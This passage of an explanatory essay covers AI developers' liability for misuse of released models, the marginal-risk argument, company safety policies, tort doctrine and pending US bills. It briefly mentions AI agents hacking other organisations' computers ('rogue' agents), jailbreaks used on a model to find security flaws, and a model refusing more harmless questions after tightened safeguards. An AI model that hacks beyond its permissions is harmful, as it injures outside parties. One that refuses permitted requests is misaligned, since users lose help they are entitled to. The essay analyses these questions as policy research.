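An open-weight rival makes the availability argument much stronger, because its developer can't take back the copies and so can't join the others later. If 90% were willing to switch and all of them could run the open-weight model, the ten developers together would stop only 1,000. But running a large model takes skill and expensive hardware, so the ten could probably still achieve a good deal. They will achieve less if websites offer the same model without safeguards to anyone with a credit card.

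Nobody seems to have measured how many criminals would switch to another model. In their brief, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards without increasing misuse. Criminals must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone. They also suggest that criminals may use a well-known model even when a more dangerous one exists. If so, the companies with the most famous chatbots have the least reason to assume that everyone they cut off will go elsewhere.

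### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no villager would notice the difference any one bandit made. Glover argues that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm, however small.

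A developer's excuse is a little different, because a fraud is easy to notice but might have happened without the developer's help. Glover was less dismissive of this excuse. If only results matter, a scientist who refuses to work on chemical weapons may achieve nothing when an equally able colleague takes the job. But people who make this excuse tend to overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others. A developer that adds a filter may make it harder for its rivals to claim that filtering is impossible.

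Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference by itself. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. For Parfit, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

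For the fraudsters who would keep switching, that group is all ten developers. If each of them could have added a cheap filter and knew that the others weren't adding one, Parfit's principle suggests that each did wrong. The comparison with the shooting isn't perfect, because a fraudster usually needs only one model, so the other nine developers contribute nothing to that fraud. The developer whose model the fraudster used is more like a gunman who shoots first while another waits around the corner, and pointing to the second gunman seems an even worse excuse.

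Some philosophers argue that an individual may do no wrong by contributing to a harm that would happen anyway. In *Which Effects?* (1997), Frank Jackson accepts that a group can do wrong together but denies that each member must therefore have done wrong, since what matters about a person's act is the difference it makes. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that it isn't wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car for fun on a sunny Sunday, because climate change will be just as bad if you stay at home. He thinks individuals should press governments to act instead.

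Even if all that matters is the difference a developer makes, it rarely knows that it will make none. Shelly Kagan makes a general argument of this sort in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a developer expects to stop 9,100 fraudsters if all nine rivals act, and only 100 otherwise. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that all nine will act, it can expect to stop 550 on average (5% of 9,100 plus 95% of 100), more than five times its first estimate of 100.

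Sinnott-Armstrong's driver also has less power to change anything than one of ten large companies does. A developer has a fairly good excuse for not withdrawing its model on its own if it has proposed a common safeguard, been open about the danger and asked for regulation, but not if it has merely noticed its rivals' behaviour and carried on. Competitors that agree to limit what they sell may breach antitrust law, so a regulator may have to set the common rule.

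### What courts ask

American courts normally begin by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This "but for" test gives a strange result when two causes are each enough to produce the injury. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a railway merged with another fire, and together they destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was a "but for" cause. Wisconsin's highest court still held the railway liable for all the damage.

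Under section 27 of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, when several acts are each enough to cause an injury at the same time, each counts as a cause. If an arsonist follows the same instructions from two chatbots, neither developer can avoid liability by arguing that the other chatbot also gave them. The injured person must still prove the rest of the claim, including that the developer was careless.

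Williams and colleagues give a harder example, in which a worker becomes ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No company alone could have prevented the disease, but courts in some places would hold each of them liable.

These rules cover causes that actually operated. If the arsonist used only one chatbot, its developer usually isn't excused by the argument that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, although the "but for" test, applied literally, might support that argument. Courts look at what caused the injury that happened, and a killer can't defend himself by proving that someone else was ready to shoot. The victim couldn't sue the rival instead, because the rival did nothing.

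The excuse is also hard to prove in practice. Jurors can read what the defendant's chatbot wrote, but to accept the excuse they would have to believe that the user would have tried a particular rival chatbot, got past its safeguards and caused the same injury.

A danger that is already under way can reduce a defendant's liability. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and was electrocuted. New Hampshire's highest court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company owed nothing for the loss of his future, because he had only moments to live. An AI developer would need similarly concrete evidence that the harm would have happened anyway, for example that an arsonist had already obtained complete instructions elsewhere and used its chatbot only to check the spelling.

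A developer takes a legal risk if it relaxes a safeguard after release because a rival has none. Williams and colleagues warn that once a company has recognised a danger and guarded against it, it can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Marginal risk and what to compare it with

Researchers discuss availability under the name of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available means. The idea became central to the debate about open-weight models with Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who found too little research to judge the marginal risk of these models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They proposed a way to assess it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

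1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how much risk exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much risk releasing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against this extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

This is much more demanding than showing that a rival's model scores similarly on a test. Suppose an open-weight model writes scam emails as well as existing hosted models do. Releasing the weights may add little risk if spam filters catch the emails whichever model wrote them, but a lot if banks have relied on hosting companies to ban the scammers. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with what is already available.

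The answer also depends on the baseline. A company can compare its new model with unaided humans, with the AI available in some earlier year, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. Suppose that ten releases in a row each add 3% to the existing risk. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by about 34%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. Comparing every release with the same fixed year would reveal the cumulative increase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a similar approach for new chemical or biological weapons, in which the help a model provides is compared with what people could do using only the best AI of 2023.

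Companies in other industries rarely justify their safety measures by comparing themselves with competitors. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

A comparison can also go out of date after release. Tse and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a new evaluation. These events should include changes at other companies. If a developer justified a weak filter by pointing to a rival with no filter, and the rival then adds one, the marginal risk from the developer's model rises even though the model hasn't changed.

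### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models, and at least six of these took competitors' models into account, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now handle the issue differently.

| | May it accept weaker safeguards because of rivals? | Main conditions |
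|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, announce the adjustment, add no meaningful overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It may use marginal risk to justify going ahead, but plans certain protections whatever rivals do | Publish the comparison with rivals; the board and an oversight trust must approve if it plays a major role |
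| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | It may count rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk | Judge the remaining risk acceptable, also considering how well its own safeguards work and past incidents |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit clause of the three. Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism when it appeared. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival should prevent OpenAI from copying the worst company in the industry. But a careless rival would still influence how far OpenAI could relax its own safeguards, and OpenAI might misjudge the rival's safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that outsiders can't see all of a company's safeguards, and that companies struggle to evaluate even their own.

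The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI thought the framework no longer suited its newest systems. The company was still using the framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra as its first model with a critical level of hacking ability (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies, such as maintaining its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. It makes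 stricter promises for cases where it has a clear lead, or where all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe.

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and the ten developers have the same kind of problem. It argues that if one company paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That argument is more serious than the claim that one company's safeguards make no difference, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about these constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't honor, and that much depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. Anthropic commits to admitting when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. It also has to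 report what it did to encourage regulation, which is roughly what Sinnott-Armstrong would ask of it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists competitors' models as one of several considerations when the company decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. The framework describes the extra risk from the company's own release as "likely low" if similar public models have few safeguards. It doesn't list this consideration for safeguards against a model acting against its developer's wishes. That distinction makes sense because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 2%.

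None of these policies would help a company defend ordinary bad advice, because they cover only severe or catastrophic risks.

### Anthropic's argument in June 2026

Anthropic used the availability argument against the US government's order to restrict Fable 5. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak that Fable 5 had found with one. It described the flaws as minor and already known. If Anthropic was right, an attacker who had only this jailbreak lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline.

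This is about the strongest form of the availability argument, because Anthropic compared specific results instead of general ability, and its later tests supported the comparison. But the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, so the government could reasonably ask whether the same jailbreak would work on harder problems that GPT-5.5 couldn't solve. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly, which made that possibility less likely but couldn't rule it out.

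OpenAI could also have defended GPT-5.5 by pointing to Fable 5. If a government accepted that excuse from every company, it could never act against a danger that several models shared. It could avoid this by setting one standard for every model. Anthropic argued that the standard behind the order, if applied to everyone, would essentially stop the leading companies from releasing new models. This objection is to the standard itself, so it would matter even if no other model could match Fable 5.

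When the same capability is available elsewhere, withdrawing it does less harm as well as less good, because honest users can switch too. If GPT-5.5 had been equal to Fable 5 in every way, the order would have prevented little harm and caused little. Anthropic had a stronger case, because the models were equal only on the simple flaws in the demonstration. People defending computer systems lost a better tool for difficult work, while attackers who relied on this jailbreak lost something they could easily replace. This was a strong reason not to shut down the whole model, but it didn't justify leaving the jailbreak unfixed.

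## Would more liability make released models safer?

More liability would probably make developers quicker to fix ordinary dangers they know about, such as a chatbot that recommends harmful doses of medicine. It would do much less to prevent a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for the damage, and it could discourage developers from looking for dangers.

The effect of more liability on safety depends largely on whether the law applies negligence, strict liability or a liability shield, which protects a developer from paying damages if it has met certain conditions, such as following an approved safety standard.

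### When is a precaution worth its cost?

In American negligence law, a precaution is reasonable, roughly, when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand, who also decided the tugboat case, put this as a formula in 1947. A defendant who didn't take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

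Suppose a developer learns that its hosted model's medical advice will injure ten people a year, at an average loss of $500,000 each. A filter that costs $2 million a year would prevent eight of the injuries, or $4 million of harm, so a careful developer installs it. A second filter would cost another $3 million a year and prevent one more injury. That is six times the harm it prevents, so leaving it out isn't careless.

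If courts judge the costs correctly, negligence and strict liability give a developer the same reason to install the first filter and skip the second. The two people who are still injured bear the $1 million loss themselves under negligence, but the developer pays them for it under strict liability.

The liability rule can decide whether the developer offers medical advice at all. Suppose the feature earns $2.5 million a year. Under negligence, the developer spends $2 million on the filter and keeps $500,000. Under strict liability, it also pays $1 million in compensation, so it loses $500,000 and drops the feature. That is the right result if the advice is worth no more to users than they pay for it, because the feature then costs $3 million and provides $2.5 million in value. But if the advice also prevents $10 million of illness that the developer can't charge for, dropping the feature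 loses far more value than it saves.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because models provide benefits that developers can't charge for. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer about medicine doses to harm themselves, it might train the model not to discuss doses, although most people who ask have good reasons. The government could subsidise developers for these benefits, but a general subsidy wouldn't give a developer any reason to answer questions about doses.

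Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that developers may escape liability under negligence law when a model behaves dangerously in ways that nobody can yet predict or prevent. Courts look for a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take, and in such cases there may be none.

Ramakrishnan answers that supplying a model despite a serious remaining danger can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it keeps selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that discovers a severe danger after release, can't fix it and keeps supplying the model. But it would be very hard to show that a model with millions of harmless uses is too harmful for anyone to use. Weil's worry therefore remains for dangers that are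 serious but don't outweigh the model's benefits.

Weil also thinks injured people will struggle to prove causation. If a developer skipped a round of tests, the injured person has to show that the tests would have prevented the injury, and nobody can trace a bad answer back through the model's weights. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

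Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law in two ways. First, when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a teenager to kill himself, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Second, developers would have to take reasonable care that their models don't do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. At present, someone cheated by an AI sales agent may be unable to sue for negligence, which rarely covers purely financial loss.

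With these changes, negligence would come close to strict liability for the worst behaviour, though a developer could still defend itself by showing it had been careful. That seems a better starting point than strict liability for every harm, provided that courts make the changes, because without them too many people with good complaints have no practical way to win under negligence.

### Can a strict rule penalise safeguards?

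Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, warns that one kind of strict liability could punish developers for adding safeguards. Under the Restatement on product liability, a manufacturer is strictly liable when its product malfunctions, meaning that it doesn't perform as the manufacturer intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when the sensors register a certain force, so if it does and the passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. But a developer that adds a filter usually intends it to achieve a result, such as blocking harmful advice. Every harmful answer that gets through is then a malfunction, however good the filter is.

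The filter in the medical example prevents eight injuries out of ten. Under this rule, the developer would be strictly liable for the two it misses, even though no reasonable filter would have prevented both. If a developer had no filter, its model would not be departing from any such intention, so the people injured would have to prove that the design was defective. They might well succeed, but it makes little sense for their case to be harder to prove than that of people injured despite a filter.

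Geistfeld would instead ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers don't expect a filter to catch everything. This test makes sense for users, but not for bystanders who never saw the warning. Ramakrishnan would let injured people rely on a similar test, but prefers to base it on what society as a whole expects, which seems fairer to bystanders.

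Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are reporters, the scholars who do the drafting, for an AI project that the American Law Institute announced in 2024. According to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, there were too few court decisions to summarise in a Restatement, so the Institute is writing Principles, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures. The Principles will cover bodily injury and property damage, and leave defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects. They should therefore help a patient who took a wrong dose, but not someone who lost their savings to a scam. The project is unfinished, and courts will be free to ignore the Principles.

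### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a company worth $50 billion discovers that its released model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion). A fix that removes the danger would cost $1 billion. Society should want this fix, because it prevents five times as much expected harm as it costs, but a company that considers only its own money will refuse, because the fix costs twice what it expects to lose.

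Neither strict liability nor negligence solves this problem, since the company faces the same bankruptcy under both. But Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often gives a company in this position a better incentive. Suppose the only available fix costs $0.3 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the fix saves the company just $0.25 billion, because the company still goes bankrupt if the disaster happens. Under negligence, a company that has taken every reasonable precaution should owe nothing, so the fix saves it the whole $0.5 billion.

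| Fix | Harm it prevents, on average | Company's saving under strict liability | Company's saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, removes the risk | $5 billion | $0.5 billion; it refuses | $0.5 billion; it refuses |
| $0.3 billion, halves the risk | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion; it refuses | $0.5 billion; it pays for the fix |

Negligence has this advantage only if the company trusts a jury to recognise its care after a $500 billion disaster, and it may well doubt that a jury would. Ramakrishnan also points out that, under either rule, a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may take even bigger risks before the trial, because only a huge profit can save it.

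Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Courts would award them in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe, while the company can still pay. In the example, the company's expected loss is $4.5 billion less than the expected harm. If the same weakness were likely to cause ten minor accidents first, punitive damages of $450 million for each would make up the difference, and the company would pay for the $1 billion fix.

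But juries would have to put a dollar value on a disaster that hasn't happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so an accident that did $10 million of harm would normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages. And some disasters may happen without smaller accidents first as a warning.

### What insurance can change

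Insurance could make a company care about losses beyond its own worth, if the law required enough of it. Suppose the company with the $1 billion fix had to carry $100 billion of liability insurance. An insurer that knew about the 1% risk would charge at least $1 billion. If the disaster would cause more damage than the insurance covered, the company would also still face an expected loss of $0.5 billion of its own money. Removing the risk would then save it at least $1.5 billion, so it would pay for the fix.

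This works only if the insurer can judge the risk and check the fix. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but there is no such record of AI disasters. If an insurer charged careful and careless developers the same, insurance could even reduce safety, because developers would no longer bear most of the cost of their mistakes. Few insurers could offer so much cover anyway. The American nuclear industry's compulsory scheme provides about $16 billion for one accident, less than a sixth of the cover in this example.

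For smaller harms, insurers could do more, such as requiring a developer to monitor its model and prepare for incidents, and charging more if it ignored complaints. They would also make sure that injured people got paid. But *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, a second article summarised by the American Law Institute, criticises supporters of broad strict liability for ignoring how much it would add to the cost of compensation through insurance. An injured person's own health insurance can often pay a hospital bill more cheaply than a lawsuit can.

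### Could liability discourage developers from looking for harm?

A company that investigates its model may produce evidence for plaintiffs, as Google did in *Garcia*. If the evidence shows that the company knew about the danger and carried on, a jury may add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for AI, because the companies hold most of the expertise and regulators do much less to make them test their products than they do in other dangerous industries.

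Under strict liability, a company could still benefit from not having evidence about its model's dangers. It would have to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, but knowledge could increase the damages, and the injured person would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Because the company would have fewer defences once causation was proved, it would gain even more than under negligence from having no evidence of it. Ramakrishnan notes that the company might even prefer publishing a model's weights to hosting it, because an attack is harder to connect to the model without logs. Under negligence, the company would at least have to consider that a court might find publishing the weights careless.

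The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case (an "adverse inference"). This would make it risky to delete evidence, but it wouldn't make a company look for problems it would rather not find. Keeping logs for six years could also mean storing people's private conversations for that long. A duty to keep flagged incidents and statistical summaries instead would be less intrusive.

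To discourage developers from staying ignorant of harms, Ramakrishnan suggests that those who lose a lawsuit should pay more than ordinary compensation if they didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or didn't hire independent investigators. In the invented timeline, a company that overlooked the signs in its logs from day 40 would then pay more than one that found and reported them. After a catastrophe, directors who hadn't brought in outside investigators could be personally liable. That might also help in the $500 billion example, because directors would want to avoid personal ruin even if their company was going bankrupt anyway.

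Protected reporting would make it safer for a company to disclose what it finds. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and they can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and didn't cause an accident. An AI law could similarly stop injured people from using a developer's report to a regulator as evidence in court. It should still let them use the logs behind the report, or a company could keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it.

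The most direct remedy is to let outsiders inspect the company, because they can look for a danger whether or not the company wants to know about it. But Ramakrishnan observes that many independent evaluators used to work for the companies they test, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access. Inspectors with a legal right of access could criticise more freely. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability law can't replace this kind of regulation, even though the article mainly defends negligence liability. That seems right, because a lawsuit usually begins only after somebody has been hurt.

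### The case against broad liability

Critics worry that broad liability would make models much less useful and only slightly safer. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that important American technologies have often developed where the law limited liability, including rocket launches, mobile phone masts, COVID vaccines, the internet and most software. Ball adds that judges created strict product liability largely without legislation, and that limits on liability tend to erode. A rule meant only for the worst chatbots could eventually cover every program that gives advice. Lawsuits also compensate people erratically, with a few winning large sums and many getting nothing.

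These objections are particularly serious after release. A developer that hears about an injury can foresee a lawsuit, but if it adds a filter, nobody sues on behalf of the thousands of people who no longer get a useful answer. Fable 5 refused more harmless questions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards under government pressure, and fear of lawsuits would push developers to tighten theirs in the same way. Even a careful developer may spend years and a great deal of money proving that it was careful, which a small company can't afford.

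Ball doesn't think the industry should simply defend the status quo, because courts could impose strict liability without waiting for legislators. Under one proposed compromise, a standards body would set good practices, and companies that followed them would be protected from lawsuits. Under another, AI systems would negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers, in return for a shield against tort claims.

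Contracts could work well between a developer and a hospital, which can compare terms and buy insurance. They are much less useful to a woman whose stalker used a chatbot, because she never agreed to one. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but neither party has much reason to offer it unless the law requires it. Ball also accepts that contracts wouldn't deal with catastrophes, and that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them.

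In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung advise legislators to be careful about safe harbours, which shield companies from liability if they comply with regulations. Regulators may fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence, and a shielded company has less reason to do more than the rules require. A standard may not cover a jailbreak discovered after it was written. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if developers lost its protection when they knew of a new danger and failed to respond reasonably.

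Liability works slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before any court had decided whether the model was defective. A lawsuit may therefore mainly affect how companies treat later models.

### Evidence from other industries

Nobody seems to have measured how liability affects the safety of AI models, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. Lawsuits can uncover dangers. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds (2016), who found that lawyers for injured people directly helped start some car recalls. Other research suggests that companies fear the harm a lawsuit does to their reputation more than the money they have to pay. This supports negligence rules over strict liability, because a trial about what the company did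 wrong is more embarrassing than one about whether its product caused an injury.

Studies of medicine are less encouraging. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed research on malpractice in 2020 and found that, in most studies, a greater risk of being sued was not clearly linked to better care. Doctors usually have insurance whose price depends little on their individual records, so they may be a poor guide to how a company that pays its own damages would behave.

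In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) estimated that accidents became about 14% less likely once a plane passed that age. Owners apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer, for example by flying less at night. Businesses that run open-weight models themselves could also take more care if they couldn't sue the developer. People who use a hosted chatbot are less likely to do so, because they control very little of what makes it safe.

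Liability can also increase or reduce innovation. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that manufacturers with higher liability costs introduced more new products up to a point, but fewer when the costs became very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied medical implants after lawsuits around 1990 made companies afraid to supply the plastics used in them, even though those companies hadn't designed the implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. The suppliers' position was fairly similar to that of a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to hospitals. If the developer were liable for everything a hospital built with the model, it might refuse to sell to hospitals.

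Vaccines are the best example of a successful liability shield. Ramakrishnan cites Nora Freeman Engstrom's conclusion that protecting manufacturers revived the American vaccine market and encouraged research. But vaccine makers need government approval before they can sell a vaccine, and a public fund compensates people injured by covered vaccines. An AI developer that wanted the same protection without similar inspection or a similar fund would be asking for much better terms than vaccine makers get.

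### The bills

American legislators have proposed nearly every combination of these rules. None of the broad proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Make developers of the most capable models answer for defects | Template for states; apparently not enacted anywhere |
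| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Impose strict liability, but only for catastrophes | Template for states; apparently not enacted anywhere |
| AI LEAD Act | Create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability | In the Senate since 2025; not law |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack | Introduced around 1 October 2026; not law |
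| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for outsiders to sue developers | Draft published in October 2026 |
| RISE Act | Shield some developers that disclose how their products work | In the Senate since 2025; not law |
| Great American AI Act | Require audits and suspend some state AI laws for three years | Draft published in June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws | Under discussion in September 2026; not law |

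California has passed two narrower laws. One prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and the other lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would cover any harm that happened from 90 days after enactment, no matter when the developer released the model. In Europe, a model can remain under the old rules because of its release date. Covering old models is fair if the developer hosts them, because it can still change or withdraw them. It is harsher on a developer that published a model's weights years earlier and can't take them back. The bill would also require courts to consider whether the developer monitored the model, investigated reports of harm, and updated or withdrew it in time. Following regulations or industry practice wouldn't be enough by itself to avoid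 liability. A developer that learned of a danger after release would therefore have a good reason to act quickly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises its companion bill, which would apply strict liability if a model caused any of these:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
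- at least $1 billion in property damage

The Future of Life Institute's bill would count the harm from one event or over any 12 months, so a hundred separate suicides linked to one chatbot in a year might qualify. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. A company worth $50 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the bill could have a real effect on disasters of that size. It would do little about a $500 billion disaster, and its key provisions don't include compulsory insurance.

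Several federal proposals followed after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers over the summer. A bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would impose civil and criminal liability for such hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters in the Senate argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley is at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, comes from House Democrat Lori Trahan (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

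The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors use in their work, as long as the developers disclose how the AI works and where it fails. Doctors can catch some mistakes that ordinary users can't, so this protection makes more sense for their tools than for a companion chatbot. But doctors can't correct a fault that the developer discovered after release and didn't disclose.

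Trahan also wrote the Great American AI Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lawyers call this kind of federal override of state law pre-emption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants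 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

All the federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) said Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections.

If a later Congress passes something like the House draft, the word "targeting" could matter a great deal. Negligence law isn't specific to AI, so an injured person could probably still sue under it. The Future of Life Institute's bills apply specifically to developers of the most advanced models, so states might have to wait three years to enforce them. A state law about monitoring or withdrawing released models would be harder to classify, because a court might decide that development ends at release or that it continues for as long as the company keeps updating the model.
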